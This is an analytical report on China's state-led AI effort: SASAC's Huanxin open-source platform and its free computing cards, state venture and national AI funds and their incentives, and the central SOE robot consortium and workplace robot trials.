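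Neither the launch reports nor the coverage of the 2026 upgrade explains how developers apply for the cards or how many hours each person can have. Other Chinese platforms have published such rules. On OpenI启智社区, another open-source community, developers spend points on computing time and may have to queue when demand is high. Those with larger projects can make a special request, which staff assess for the project's value and feasibility. The National Supercomputing Internet, which links computing centres across China, gives every new user 200 card-hours, according to 财讯网's *国家最大算力网络接入十万卡超智融合算力池* (2026). Users can earn 20 more by filling in a research profile and another 20 for each friend they invite.

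"Open source" has a narrower meaning for AI models than for ordinary software. It mainly means that the developer has released the model's weights (its parameters), according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines and adapt it, but they often can't see the data it was trained on.

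The launch reports don't mention a common licence for Huanxin's models and datasets. A model copied from another site normally keeps the licence its developer chose, so a company that plans to sell a product has to check the terms of each model and dataset it uses. Ten of the models at launch were closed, so users could presumably query them but not download them.

### Growth since the launch

The table combines the launch figures with those Xinhua gave in February 2026 and 陈 gave in September. The July figures come from Xinhua and from 千龙网's *从基础能力汇聚全面迈入产业深度赋能 人工智能开源“焕新社区”2.0版发布* (2026).

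| Date | Free domestic cards | Models | Datasets | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, launch | Over 2,000 | 284 | 18 categories | Over 90 companies, 50 universities and 20 other organizations |
| February 2026 | 2,200 | Over 4,700 | 1,200 | Ten times as many users as at launch |
| July 2026, version 2.0 | Over 2,000 | Over 20,000 | Over 3,000 | Over 280 partners |
| September 2026 | Not given | Over 30,000 | 4,000 | Over 30,000 developers |

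The number of models rose about a hundredfold in 14 months, while the number of free cards hardly changed. Adding a model requires little more than storage space, but only one developer can use a card at a time, so each developer's share of the computing power shrank as more people joined.

The participation figures are harder to compare because SASAC has counted users, partners and developers at different times. If the 30,000 developers in September include everyone who had joined by February, the platform started with 3,000 users at most. It had about 160 organizations at launch and 280 partners a year later, which is solid growth, but the number of models grew much faster.

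Of the three private partners Xinhua named in February, Huawei and Moore Threads have a clear reason to take part, because their chips become more attractive to buyers when more software runs on them. Unitree might want models for its robots, or it might want state companies as customers. Xinhua did not report what any of the three contributes.

### Original models and copies

Nobody has published a breakdown of the 30,000 models by origin. The only detailed figure dates from the launch, when central SOEs had developed 78 of the 284 models (27%), all of them industry models, according to Science and Technology Daily. The newspaper described much of the rest as the industry's best open-source base models, which suggests the platform carried copies of well-known models from the start.

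The proportion of models from central SOEs is almost certainly much lower now. The platform added about 10,000 models between mid-July and late September, or roughly 140 a day, and central SOEs can't have been training new ones at that rate. Even if they had contributed 1,000 by September, that would be 3% of the total. Most of the others are probably copies, different sizes of the same model, or versions that users have adapted.

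Models also differ in how original they are. Zhao Guangli's *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区* (2026) describes six models and model families that appeared on the National Supercomputing Internet within a month. The developers of at least four built on another organization's model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM or DeepSeek. Another of the six was Xing4.0 from China Telecom, a state operator that supplies Huanxin's cards but also offers its models on this competing state platform.

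The size of the catalogue is a poor measure of what central SOEs have given away, because it includes copies. These can still be useful to developers in China, who may download them faster from a domestic server than from a foreign site. A copy already adapted to a Chinese chip can also save weeks of work.

### What 2,200 cards amount to

Huanxin has 2,200 cards and 30,000 registered developers, or about 14 developers per card. If all the cards ran continuously and developers shared them equally, each developer would get about 54 card-hours a month. Many registered developers are probably inactive, which leaves more for the rest. Giving every Huanxin developer the 200 card-hours in the National Supercomputing Internet's welcome package would occupy all of Huanxin's cards for 114 days.

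A standard rule of thumb gives an idea of what the cards could do together. Training a model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens:

1. The work is 6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion = 4.2 × 10²² operations.
2. SASAC has not specified the cards' speed. When Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, it gave the chip's peak as 256 trillion operations per second. If every card matches this and training uses 30% of the peak, the 2,200 cards together perform about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.
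3. Dividing the work by the speed gives about 249,000 seconds, or just under three days.

Cards three times as fast would need one day. But both results require the cards to work as a single cluster, which they almost certainly can't, because they belong to three operators and come in many types. 千龙网 reported that the platform now offers 13 types of computing. If these are 13 kinds of card in equal numbers, a developer could use about 170 compatible cards at once, and the training would take 37 days, during which nobody else could use that kind of card.

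The same training would take about an hour and a half on the Dawning 8000, which the computer maker Sugon exhibited in July, assuming cards of equal speed and efficiency. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes the machine as China's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 cards. It has 45 times as many cards as Huanxin offers. By the end of 2025, China had 42 smaller clusters with around 10,000 cards each, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry bulletin.

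Huanxin's cards are much better suited to adapting a model than to training one from scratch. On the same assumptions, training a 7-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens, about a thousand books, takes about 15 card-hours. An equal share would cover three such jobs a month. This is enough for a university group or a start-up to build a small industry model if it has suitable data.

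The cost to the operators is modest. The National Supercomputing Internet values its welcome package at about 1,000 yuan, including storage and tokens, so its card-hours are worth at most 5 yuan each. At that price, a year of computing on 2,200 cards would be worth up to 96 million yuan (about $14 million). Central SOEs spent more than 10,000 times as much on research and development in 2025. SASAC could easily afford to double the number of free cards, though the chip shortage might prevent it.

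### Version 2.0

SASAC released version 2.0 on July 17, 2026. The main change for users looking for industry-specific material is a set of six sector zones, some new and some upgraded. A zone presumably gathers the models, data and tasks of one industry in one place, so that a hospital software company doesn't have to search through thousands of unrelated models. The six zones are:

- communications
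- safety and security (the Chinese word, 安全, covers both)
- electricity
- healthcare
- rail transit
- transport

The six zones mostly match the strengths of central SOEs, which run the phone networks and most of the grid and build the trains. Healthcare is a less obvious choice, since central SOEs don't run most of China's hospitals. None of the zones covers steel, although SASAC's best-known example of industrial AI is Baowu's furnace controller.

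Version 2.0 also includes a space where developers can train models on central SOEs' data. Like other trusted data spaces, it keeps the data under the owner's control. Participants divide the income according to the value each contributed.

Dividing the income this way could give companies a reason to share good data, but someone has to measure what each company's data is worth. One method is to train the model with and without a company's data and compare the results. With five contributors, this would mean training it six times, once on all the data and once without each company's data. That is affordable for a small industry model, but much less so for a large one. The method can also undervalue useful data. If two grid companies contribute similar fault records, removing either set may make little difference, even though the model needs one of them.

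The 13 types of computing may be the most useful part of the upgrade for chipmakers. 千龙网 reported that they cover domestic chips that hold more than 90% of the market. A developer could test the same model on several makes of chip before buying any, and chipmakers would find out where their software fails. These tests need only a few cards of each type, so the small total matters less.

SASAC also started a new season of the platform's AI application contest and a training scheme for people who combine AI skills with industry knowledge, and began giving young scientists more support. These measures could attract developers who would otherwise have little reason to visit a platform run by state companies.

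### The intelligent software factory

At the same event, SASAC started a project to build an "intelligent software factory" (智能软件工厂), bringing together the development teams of a first group of 13 central SOEs, which had previously run separate pilots. Xinhua reported that they would build a shared system for producing software, show that it works and then copy it widely. The name suggests that AI would do much of the programming, but Xinhua did not describe the technology or name the 13 companies.

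In such a system, an engineer might describe a tool for scheduling pump maintenance. An AI model would write the program and a set of tests, and other software would check the result for security flaws. After an engineer approved it, the program would go into a library where other companies could find and adapt it.

The savings from sharing depend on how much each company must adapt the shared software. Suppose 13 companies each need a maintenance system and would pay 10 million yuan to build one separately, or 130 million in total. If they built a common core for 10 million and each spent 2 million adapting it, the total would fall to 36 million. If each spent 9 million adapting it, the total would be 127 million, a saving of only 3 million. Software for purchasing and maintenance records probably needs less adapting than software that controls a power station or a steel furnace.

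A security flaw in a shared module could expose a pipeline, a port and a phone network at the same time, although the companies could also fix it once for everyone. AI makes programs cheaper to write, which weakens the financial case for sharing them and makes checking a larger part of the cost. The 13 companies may therefore gain more from common tests and security rules than from a common library.

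Securities Times' *国务院国资委：将深入推进央企“AI+”专项行动* (2026) presents the factory and Huanxin 2.0 as parts of SASAC's effort to build an open-source ecosystem that benefits everyone involved. For now, the factory is a project among central SOEs. Neither Xinhua nor Securities Times reported whether small software companies can join it or use its programs.

### Other open-source platforms

The obvious comparison is with Hugging Face, the American site where developers around the world share models and datasets. It hosts millions of models and publishes download counts for them. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads there in a year, more than any other country's, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Chinese developers therefore already have a worldwide audience without Huanxin.

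ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, is the closest Chinese equivalent. Alibaba and China Mobile have similar commercial reasons for running an open platform, since both develop models and sell computing power to model users. Huanxin's advantage over both sites is its connection to state companies. A developer can get a base model from any of the three, but it is much harder to find a labelled set of power-grid faults and a grid company that wants help with them outside Huanxin.

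Huanxin also competes with other state-backed platforms. At a press conference in October 2026, industry ministry official Wei Wei named the creation of AtomGit, an open-source community, among the ministry's achievements, according to 看点时报's *国新办新闻发布会｜工信部提及AtomGit* (2026). AtomGit combines code, models, datasets and computing services, and hosts more than ten robotics projects. The National Supercomputing Internet has 250,000 GPU cards, over 100 times as many as Huanxin's free pool, but charges for most of their use.

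With several platforms available, developers can choose among them or upload the same model to all of them. But users have to search in several places, and each platform may count the same model in its own total. SASAC can steer central SOEs to Huanxin, but private developers will use the platforms where they find users.

### Evidence of open benefit

In September, Dai Xi said that SASAC would open Huanxin further and make the results of AI fairly accessible. This promise has some basis, since the cards are free, SASAC invites individuals as well as companies to use the platform, and central SOEs have put at least some of their own models on it. Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecoms industry association, told China Daily that scarce industry data and an inefficient supply of computing power were holding back AI in China, and that the platform would especially help small and medium-sized companies.

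Huanxin's 30,000 developers are a respectable number for a young platform. 上海市经济信息化委 (2025), Shanghai's economy and information technology commission, required at least 10,000 registered developers when it invited general AI open-source communities to apply for recognition. Huanxin has three times as many, if SASAC also counts registrations. But China's national-level AI open-source communities together have more than 11 million users, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push* (2026). Huanxin's total is about 0.3% of that, although "users" may include people who only try out a model.

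Registrations are also poor evidence of what people do after they sign up. SASAC's published totals don't include downloads, card-hours used or the number of products developers have built. Shanghai's commission, by contrast, required individual open-source products to have at least 10,000 downloads across all platforms. Download counts for Huanxin's 4,000 datasets would show whether outsiders want the data that central SOEs have released.

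It is also unclear how much of the benefit reaches small companies. 千龙网 reported in July that the platform had supported the work of more than 100 central SOEs and universities, but gave no figure for small businesses. These are legitimate users, but many could get computing power without Huanxin. The share of free card-hours that goes to small companies would be a much better test of SASAC's promise than growth in the number of models.

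China Mobile could benefit even if most developers use only a few free hours. A start-up that adapts its software to the cards on Huanxin will need more capacity once it has customers, and China Mobile can sell it that capacity.

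## State investment and venture funds for AI

The consortium's fifth priority area, links between industry and finance, concerns how companies pay for AI projects. Xinhua's report on the consortium's founding gave no budget, and none has been published since. Members presumably pay for joint work themselves or raise the money elsewhere.

### Four sources of money

If a grid company wants to try a start-up's system for finding faults in power lines, the simplest source of money is the grid company's own budget. The company pays the start-up to adapt and install the system, and bears the loss if the system doesn't work.

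A state venture fund can buy shares in a start-up instead of lending it money. The start-up doesn't have to repay the investment on a fixed date, so it can hire engineers long before it has sales. The fund makes a profit only if it can later sell the shares for more than it paid.

Bank loans are harder to get. At 4% interest, one complete loss wipes out a year's interest on 25 loans of the same size. Banks therefore want collateral or a steady income, and most AI start-ups have neither. Some banks instead buy shares through investment subsidiaries. 姚 (2026), in *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金*, describes a Shenzhen fund that a Bank of Communications subsidiary set up with local state investors. The fund will run for ten years, has a target size of 2 billion yuan and covers fields including AI and robots.

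Finally, the start-up can borrow against a purchase contract. If the grid company orders 10 million yuan of equipment and the start-up needs 6 million for parts and wages, a bank might lend the 6 million and collect repayment directly from the grid company. Six months' interest at 4% would be 120,000 yuan. The grid company can pay, but the start-up might still fail to deliver a working system. The bank's risk falls sharply once the grid company has accepted the system and confirmed what it owes. Consortium members could help suppliers at little cost by agreeing to inspect products and confirm debts quickly, though Xinhua reported no such arrangement.

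### What the investment totals cover

SASAC publishes several very large investment totals. The 2026 figures below come from Xinhua's *China's central SOEs set priorities in push to sharpen core competitiveness* (2026), and the 2025 figures come from People's Daily.

| Total | Amount | Period | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 591 billion yuan | January to August 2026 | All fields of research |
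| Fixed-asset investment | 5.1 trillion yuan | 2025 | Buildings, equipment and other lasting assets |
| Strategic emerging industries | 2.5 trillion yuan | 2025 | AI along with many other industries |
| Strategic emerging industries | 1.2 trillion yuan | January to August 2026 | As above |
| "Six networks" | About 2 trillion yuan | Planned for 2026 | Water, power grids, computing, communications, underground urban pipelines and logistics |

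SASAC has not published what share of any of these totals goes to AI, or a figure for the computing network, which is only one of the six networks. Even a large purchase of AI cards is a tiny part of a total this size. If a card costs 100,000 yuan, the roughly 42,000 cards in China Telecom's November tender would cost 4.2 billion yuan, or 0.2% of the planned 2 trillion.

Adding the totals would count some money more than once. A telecoms operator's new data centre, for example, could count as a fixed asset, an investment in an emerging industry and part of the computing network.

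The totals also cover different types of investment. People's Daily reported that strategic emerging industries received 41.8% of central SOEs' total investment in 2025. This implies a total of about 6 trillion yuan, 0.9 trillion more than the SOEs' fixed-asset investment. The difference probably includes purchases of shares in other companies.

Central SOEs' R&D spending grew by 2.7% in the first eight months of 2026 and averaged 74 billion yuan a month. SASAC official Wang Shaofei expects it to exceed 1 trillion yuan for the full year, which would require spending about 102 billion a month from September. The SOEs spent 1.1 trillion in 2025, so Wang's forecast allows for a small rise or a small fall.

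### SASAC's fund for emerging industries

SASAC launched a venture fund for central SOEs in October 2025, more than three months before Xinhua reported on the consortium. The fund raised 51 billion yuan in its first phase. China Reform Holdings, a state investment company, manages it and plans to contribute about 15 billion. According to Zhang (2025), in *China Forms USD7.2 Billion Fund for Central SOEs*, the other backers include a district of Beijing and more than a dozen central SOEs, among them China Mobile, Sinopec and two other oil companies.

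The fund has five years to invest, with a possible two-year extension, and then eight years to manage and sell its holdings. If it invested evenly over five years, it would spend about 10 billion yuan a year, less than 1% of what central SOEs spend on R&D. AI would get only part of this money, because the fund also covers aerospace, quantum technology and other fields.

It is unclear how much of the money private start-ups will receive. *Fund for SOEs in place to spur innovation* (Ren, 2025) describes the fund as dedicated to investing in central SOEs themselves. The fund's clearest AI investment so far is in another fund, which it set up in July 2026 with China Telecom and a Shanghai state fund to invest in computing, data, models and applications (Shanghai Securities News, *耐心资本密集落子 央企系基金加速布局硬科技*, 2026). Through the first fund, China Mobile is therefore helping to finance an AI fund of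 China Telecom, one of its main competitors.

### The national AI fund's investments

The industry and finance ministries established the 60.06 billion yuan national AI industry investment fund in January 2025. Its two backers are a Shanghai investment company and the third phase of the "Big Fund", which China created to invest in chips, according to Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations*. The Big Fund supplied 60 billion yuan, and the AI fund will run for 13 years, according to the investment column 战投观察 (2026), in *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计*.

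By October 2026 the fund had disclosed three direct investments, all in leading model developers, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). It put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek's first funding round, which valued the company at 350 billion yuan. It also invested in Moonshot at a $35 billion valuation, and paid 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% of Kling AI, a video generator that the short-video company Kuaishou developed.

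战投观察 found about 16 holdings, including the robot makers DEEP Robotics and Galbot, by combining company registrations with press reports, which is less reliable than using companies' own filings. The column could trace only about 5.4 billion yuan of spending, less than 10% of the fund. That pace is not necessarily slow for a fund with 13 years to run, and the fund may also have made undisclosed investments.

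The three investments Caixin reported depart sharply from the policy of investing early and in small companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot were already among China's best-known AI developers. The fund's stake in DeepSeek is about 0.28%, which gives it little influence over the company.

China Mobile's 26-billion-yuan "chain leader" fund is closer to what the consortium's fifth area seems to describe. According to 战投观察, about 43 of its 58 investments are in AI, quantum technology or robots, including Unitree and Moore Threads. China Mobile can also be a customer of these companies. One quantum company already supplied its cloud business before the fund invested, and the two now do research together. However, an operator that owns part of a supplier may favour that supplier's products over better or cheaper ones.

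### Why managers avoid risk

Central SOEs have traditionally preferred to invest in mature companies because they must preserve and increase the value of state assets, and most early-stage investments carry a high risk of loss. A manager who backs a start-up, like one who buys an unproven product, can expect more blame for a failure than credit for a success.

For example, a hypothetical fund might invest 100 million yuan in each of ten AI start-ups and sell its remaining stakes after ten years.

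| Result | Companies | Invested (million yuan) | Returned (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails completely | 5 | 500 | 0 |
| Returns half | 2 | 200 | 100 |
| Breaks even | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Returns three times the investment | 1 | 100 | 300 |
| Returns 15 times the investment | 1 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Total | 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The fund doubles its money, a return of about 7.2% a year, even though seven of its ten investments lose money. If a more cautious manager put the same amount into ten mature companies and each returned 130 million yuan, no investment would lose money, but the fund would make only 2.7% a year. An assessor who counted failed investments would prefer the cautious manager, even though that fund earned the state 700 million yuan less.

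Annual assessment creates a similar problem because failures tend to come early. If the five worst start-ups close by the fourth year and the best one isn't sold until the tenth, the fund will look like a failure for most of its life.

In December 2024 SASAC and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, encouraged central SOEs to set up venture funds for early and long-term investments. In January 2025 the *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025) set rules for government investment funds, which use money from public budgets. Under these rules, assessors should not judge a fund simply on one project's or one year's profit or loss. Shanghai Securities News reported that rules in effect since January 2026 set out in more detail when central SOE managers are exempt from blame for venture losses.

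The exemption matters as much as the portfolio assessment, because without it investigators could still pursue a manager over one of the seven losses even if the fund received a good overall grade. But the exemption has to exclude managers who invest in a friend's company or ignore obvious warnings. Assessors therefore need records of how a manager reached each decision, including the information the fund had at the time.

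Some funds also have quotas for early investments. China Telecom's 1.5 billion yuan quantum fund must make at least half of its investments in companies raising their Series A round, usually the first large one, or an earlier round. The quota is based on the number of companies, not the amount invested. A fund that put 20 million yuan into each of five young companies and 200 million into each of five mature ones would meet the quota with only 9% of its money in young companies.

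Luck still affects the result when a fund is judged on its whole portfolio. If each of ten start-ups has an independent 10% chance of becoming a big success, 35% of such funds will have none. In the example, if the one big success had failed too, the fund would have been left with half its original money. With 50 investments, the chance of having no big success falls to about 0.5%, but only if the companies don't all depend on the same market.

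The example also shows how investing late limits returns. For the national AI fund to make 15 times its money on DeepSeek, the company would have to be worth more than 5 trillion yuan (about $780 billion), even if it never issued another share.

### Patient money, crowding out and duplication

The argument for state funds is that they can hold investments longer than private funds, which generally have to return money to their investors on a schedule that may be too short for developing a new chip or robot. Li Xuenan, a finance professor at Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, told Ren that government-guided funds can finance risky fields whose benefits spread well beyond the investor. Li also considers them more efficient than subsidies because a successful fund can reinvest its gains.

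However, even a fund with a long term may be able to withdraw its money early. The national AI fund's agreement with Kling includes redemption rights, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026). Such rights typically let an investor sell its shares back to the company if the company misses an agreed goal, such as listing on a stock exchange by a certain date. TechNode did not report the conditions. If they are strict, Kling could have to pay back 1.4 billion yuan when its business is doing badly.

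State investors also dominate Chinese private equity, supplying more than 90% of committed capital in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). The investment banker Wang Ran argued in 2024 that the aims of local state investors can conflict directly with those of commercial ones, as reported in *探索国资参与创投最优模式* (杨, 2024). For example, a city fund may want a company to build a factory locally when the company would do better elsewhere.

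The 90% figure does not prove that state money drove private investors out. Chen also reported that Western funds and wealthy Chinese investors had retreated. If the state invests 80 yuan and private investors cut their investment from 20 yuan to 8, the state's share rises from 80% to 91% without any increase in state spending.

Some evidence suggests that state investment attracts private money. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* summarises a 2024 study in which Martin Beraja and colleagues examined investments between 2000 and 2023. Among AI companies with both government and private venture funding, 71% received government money first. Beraja and colleagues think private funds treat a government investment as a signal, especially when they have little other information about a company. But the order alone doesn't show that private funds would have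 stayed away without the government investment.

In the same study, state funds often backed companies that had produced less software than those with private funding. The state-backed companies' output then grew faster, by 500%, but did not overtake that of the privately funded companies. The funds may have judged neglected companies well, or the growth may simply be the effect of giving money to companies that had little. According to the Stanford summary, it is unclear whether the innovation justifies the cost.

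Duplication among state funds is easier to see. China had more than 2,000 government investment funds in mid-2024, managing about 4.5 trillion yuan, and He Jie, an economic policy adviser, said their investments overlapped heavily, according to 杨 (2025), in *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图*. Among robot makers, for example, the national AI fund, China Mobile's fund and the China Internet Investment Fund, another national fund, all own shares in Galbot, and the last two also backed Unitree. When Unitree went public in August 2026, investment arms of the oil company CNPC and China Southern Power Grid each bought about 136 million yuan of its shares, according to CFi.CN's *两大能源央企参投宇树科技* (2026).

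Venture funds often invest together, partly to share risk, and an oil company and a grid company could both have uses for robots. But when several state funds own the same companies, the state is less diversified than the number of funds suggests, and the funds will all lose money at once if demand for humanoid robots disappoints.

The government has tried to limit the overlap. Under *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), a set of national trial rules, government funds should avoid duplicated competition and crowding out private capital. According to *从扩规模到提质量* (王, 2026), an analysis for a credit rating agency, further rules in June restricted the creation of new funds and called for mergers of similar or inefficient ones. The June rules also target loans disguised as equity investments.

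These aims are hard to combine with the rest of the policy. The trial rules also require government funds to invest in line with national plans and lists of encouraged industries, and Xinhua's *China issues government investment fund evaluation rules* (2026) reports that the NDRC will evaluate how well they do so. Fund managers who follow the same national priorities will tend to choose the same industries. The rules for holding managers responsible could strengthen this tendency, because managers can more easily defend a failed investment in a company that other state funds also chose.

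## The robot consortium and robot trials in real workplaces

State funds own shares in several robot makers, but the makers also need regular work for their robots. Central SOEs have plenty of such work, much of it dangerous. In June 2026 SASAC and the industry ministry (MIIT) started a programme of robot trials in real workplaces. In August central SOEs and their partners set up an innovation consortium for robots, and in December SASAC announced stricter supervision of all its innovation consortia.

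### The robot innovation consortium

The robot consortium became public on August 21, during the World Robot Conference in Beijing. China North Industries Group leads it, and its more than 100 members include central SOEs, private companies, universities, research institutes and learned societies.

It makes some sense for an arms maker to lead the consortium, because many of the jobs that central SOEs want to give to robots are dangerous. The arms maker itself contributed a range of machines for "special operations" (特种作业), a term that usually covers work such as firefighting and handling explosives. Its military business could still deter some companies. According to *Embodied AI*, a 2026 report by MERICS, a Berlin think-tank that studies China, many Chinese robot firms try to avoid military uses but may find this increasingly difficult.

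At the launch, the consortium published ten achievements and ten high-value scenarios. People's Daily Online listed them by name only. Four of the achievements are parts or materials: a linear joint, a roller screw, a magnet and a lightweight aluminium structure. Most of the others are machines or software for a specific job, such as laying deep-sea cables, assembling tunnel linings or picking tomatoes. State Grid's entry is a set of international standards for power-industry robots. Judging by the names, none of the achievements is a computer chip or a general-purpose model for controlling robots.

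The scenarios are just as specialised and include taking steel samples from a converter, delivering parts in car factories, moving airport luggage and fitting sections of a ship's hull together.

Central SOEs also had a joint stand at the conference for the first time, with 263 exhibits from 48 companies. *Chinese Central SOEs Shift Focus to Industrial Robots From Acrobats* (Zhu, 2026) counted these as 263 robots, but Science and Technology Daily reported that the display also included basic materials, components and software, so the number of robots was smaller.

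### Live power lines and stacked boxes

One of the ten scenarios is inspecting and maintaining live transmission lines at all voltage levels. If a grid company switches a line off for repairs, it has to reroute the electricity or leave customers without power, so crews do some jobs on live lines, in conductive suits, high above the ground.

A robot that replaces them first has to get onto the wire, perhaps from a drone or a hoist. It then takes on the wire's voltage, so it must not come too close to the tower or another wire. Its electronics need shielding from the strong electric field. To get past clamps and spacers, it has to release one gripper at a time. It must find a broken strand or a loose bolt and make the repair while the wire sways. A dropped tool could cause a short circuit.

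Covering "all voltage levels" makes the job much harder. A 110-kilovolt line may have a single wire while a 1,000-kilovolt line has a bundle of eight, and the safe distances also differ. A gripper that fits one may not fit the other, so the consortium probably needs several types of machine.

Another scenario is unstacking and carrying storage boxes at a logistics hub. This is easy for a person and surprisingly awkward for a robot, which has to:

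1. find the edges of the top box, although identical boxes pushed together can look like one surface;
2. grip the box without knowing its weight, and lift it without dragging the next one along;
3. put it down in the right place, then look again, because the stack may have shifted.

The robot also has to reach above shoulder height for the first boxes and close to the floor for the last ones.

China Logistics, a central SOE, showed five devices that divide up warehouse work. One brings in heavy loads, a wheeled robot with an arm unstacks boxes, a two-armed robot picks out items, and a two-legged humanoid carries boxes to the next station. The fifth is a dexterous hand that a person controls remotely, presumably for items the others can't handle. Only the humanoid walks, which is sensible because wheels are cheaper and steadier than legs on a flat floor.

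Linking machines together also compounds their errors. If each of the four handling stages succeeds 99% of the time, 96% of orders get through all four without help, but at 80% per stage only 41% do.

### The June trial programme

MIIT and SASAC addressed their June notice to central SOEs and to ten provinces and cities: Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shandong, Hubei, Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan. Each of the ten must choose at least 20 workplaces, and each participating central SOE must choose at least 10. A workplace can be as small as one workstation on a production line. The two agencies wanted tasks with clear requirements and a plausible economic case, and told users to change their sites as little as possible.

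For each workplace, the user, a robot maker or service provider, and their suppliers and research partners form a team. A trial then goes roughly as follows:

1. The user opens the site, sets numerical targets and provides data on how people do the job.
2. The robot practises there. The team records its movements and the forces it applies, including what happens during faults and interruptions.
3. Developers use these records to retrain the robot's model, while suppliers improve parts that wear out or overheat.
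4. The user, or an outside tester it hires, measures the success rate, efficiency, safety and cost, and writes a report.
5. If the robot passes, the province or company puts it to work in similar places.

The second and third steps matter most because failures are valuable training data. 王 and 张 (2026) reported in China Information News that Wang Yu, a professor at Tsinghua University, recommended training robots on their failed attempts so that their success rate can rise from 80% to 99%. A demonstration produces few failures because the exhibitor has already removed most of the things that could go wrong.

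MIIT and SASAC set two numerical targets for the end of 2026: more than 100 high-value scenarios, and the capacity to deploy robots at a scale of 万台级, literally the "ten-thousand-unit level". The term can mean anything from 10,000 to just under 100,000, so it could be translated as "tens of thousands", but 10,000 would meet the target. Because the target is for capacity, it does not require that many robots to be at work. The programme covers four-legged robots as well as humanoids.

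The first target looks easy to meet. The ten provinces and cities alone must choose 200 workplaces. If the 48 central SOEs that exhibited in August also took part, they would add 480, making 680. Fewer than one in six of these would have to become a high-value scenario to meet the target.

Reaching 10,000 robots is harder, since it would take about 15 in each of those 680 workplaces. Most would have to come from repeating successful trials at other workplaces. China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* argues that quotas and copying together make the drive a way for the state to scale up the industry, rather than another demonstration programme.

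Quotas can also encourage poor choices, since a company that has to find ten workplaces may include some where a conveyor belt would work better. The company also writes the test and decides whether the robot passes, and the ministries have promised preferential treatment in policies and projects to companies and regions with good results. Managers who want the robot to work have a reason to be strict, unlike those who only need to fill the quota. Independent tests would help, but the ministries made them optional.

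They also encouraged leasing and payment by results, which would leave more of the risk with the supplier. For example, a user that pays per box moved loses little if the robot stands idle.

Participants had to report their results to MIIT and SASAC by November 30. Neither had announced overall results by early December, so it is too soon to tell whether either target was met. In August, Science and Technology Daily described central SOEs' robots as already in routine, large-scale use, but did not say how many robots there were or how many hours they had worked.

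### The link with the February consortium

No available source connects the robot innovation consortium with the consortium that Xinhua reported in February. According to the June notice, MIIT and SASAC planned to spread the lessons of the trials through several existing channels, including an "AI+" embodied intelligence industrial community ("AI+"具身智能产业共同体). The mention of this community is a clue about the February consortium.

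This is very close to the Chinese name the February consortium would have if Xinhua's translator used "consortium" for 共同体. The ministries did not give the community's founding date or members, so the match does not prove that the two are the same group. Still, no other known grouping fits, and the notice is the best Chinese evidence so far of the consortium's name.

If they are the same, the February consortium was still part of SASAC's plans in June and had at least a small role in publicising successful trials. It would also be separate from the robot innovation consortium, which appeared two months later under a different Chinese term, though companies could belong to both.

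### Strong hardware and American software

The robot consortium is starting from a strong industrial base. According to MERICS, China installed more industrial robots in its factories over the last five years than all other countries combined, and in 2024 Chinese companies supplied over 57% of the domestic market. Most of these machines are fixed in place and do one job. China makes more than half a million industrial robots a year, but in 2025 it made only 12,800 humanoids, about 90% of the world total.

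Chinese companies shipped more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total, according to APP's *China’s humanoid robot industry surges to commanding global lead* (2026), which cites an industry report from the conference. That is about six times the average rate of 2025. The June target is less impressive by comparison, because 10,000 robots would be only a quarter of those six months' shipments.

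Much of this strength comes from electric cars. Batteries, cameras and motors for cars also suit robots, and China has 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid parts. Its weak points include precision components. German and Japanese companies supply 90% of certain ball screws, which turn a motor's rotation into accurate straight-line movement. The consortium's achievements include a roller screw from China State Shipbuilding, which does a similar job and could help to fill this gap.

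Software is a bigger gap. Many developers now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the box on the belt" into movements. MERICS found that Chinese teams were making progress with these models in particular areas but still lacked general-purpose ones, and that American companies led the field.

Nvidia supplies the chips and tools that many Chinese developers use. Its Jetson modules are small computers that go inside a robot. UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first companies to receive the latest version, Jetson Thor. Unitree teaches its robots complex movements in Nvidia's simulation software, where they can fall thousands of times without damage. Galbot used similar software to create training data for robotic hands.

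This makes the dependence harder to end than a shortage of one chip, because a robot maker that changes supplier may also have to adapt its control software and training methods. US export rules have focused on data-centre chips so far, but MERICS warns that the rules could extend to robot chips as these become more powerful. The consortium's achievements don't address this risk directly.

Chinese robot makers also find it hard to pool their data. Wang Zhongyuan, who heads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told China Information News that one company's data on grasping are often useless to another, because each defines movements differently and uses its own formats. MIIT and more than 120 companies and institutes published a set of standards in early 2026 to deal with this and other problems. More than 140 companies were making humanoid robots in 2025, so they will take time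 to agree.

Two robots of the same model can behave differently. Chen Jianyu, founder of robot maker Robotera, recalled that unevenly applied glue in some motors had made robots move abnormally. An AI model can amplify such small differences, so manufacturers have to calibrate each machine.

### Reliability outside demonstrations

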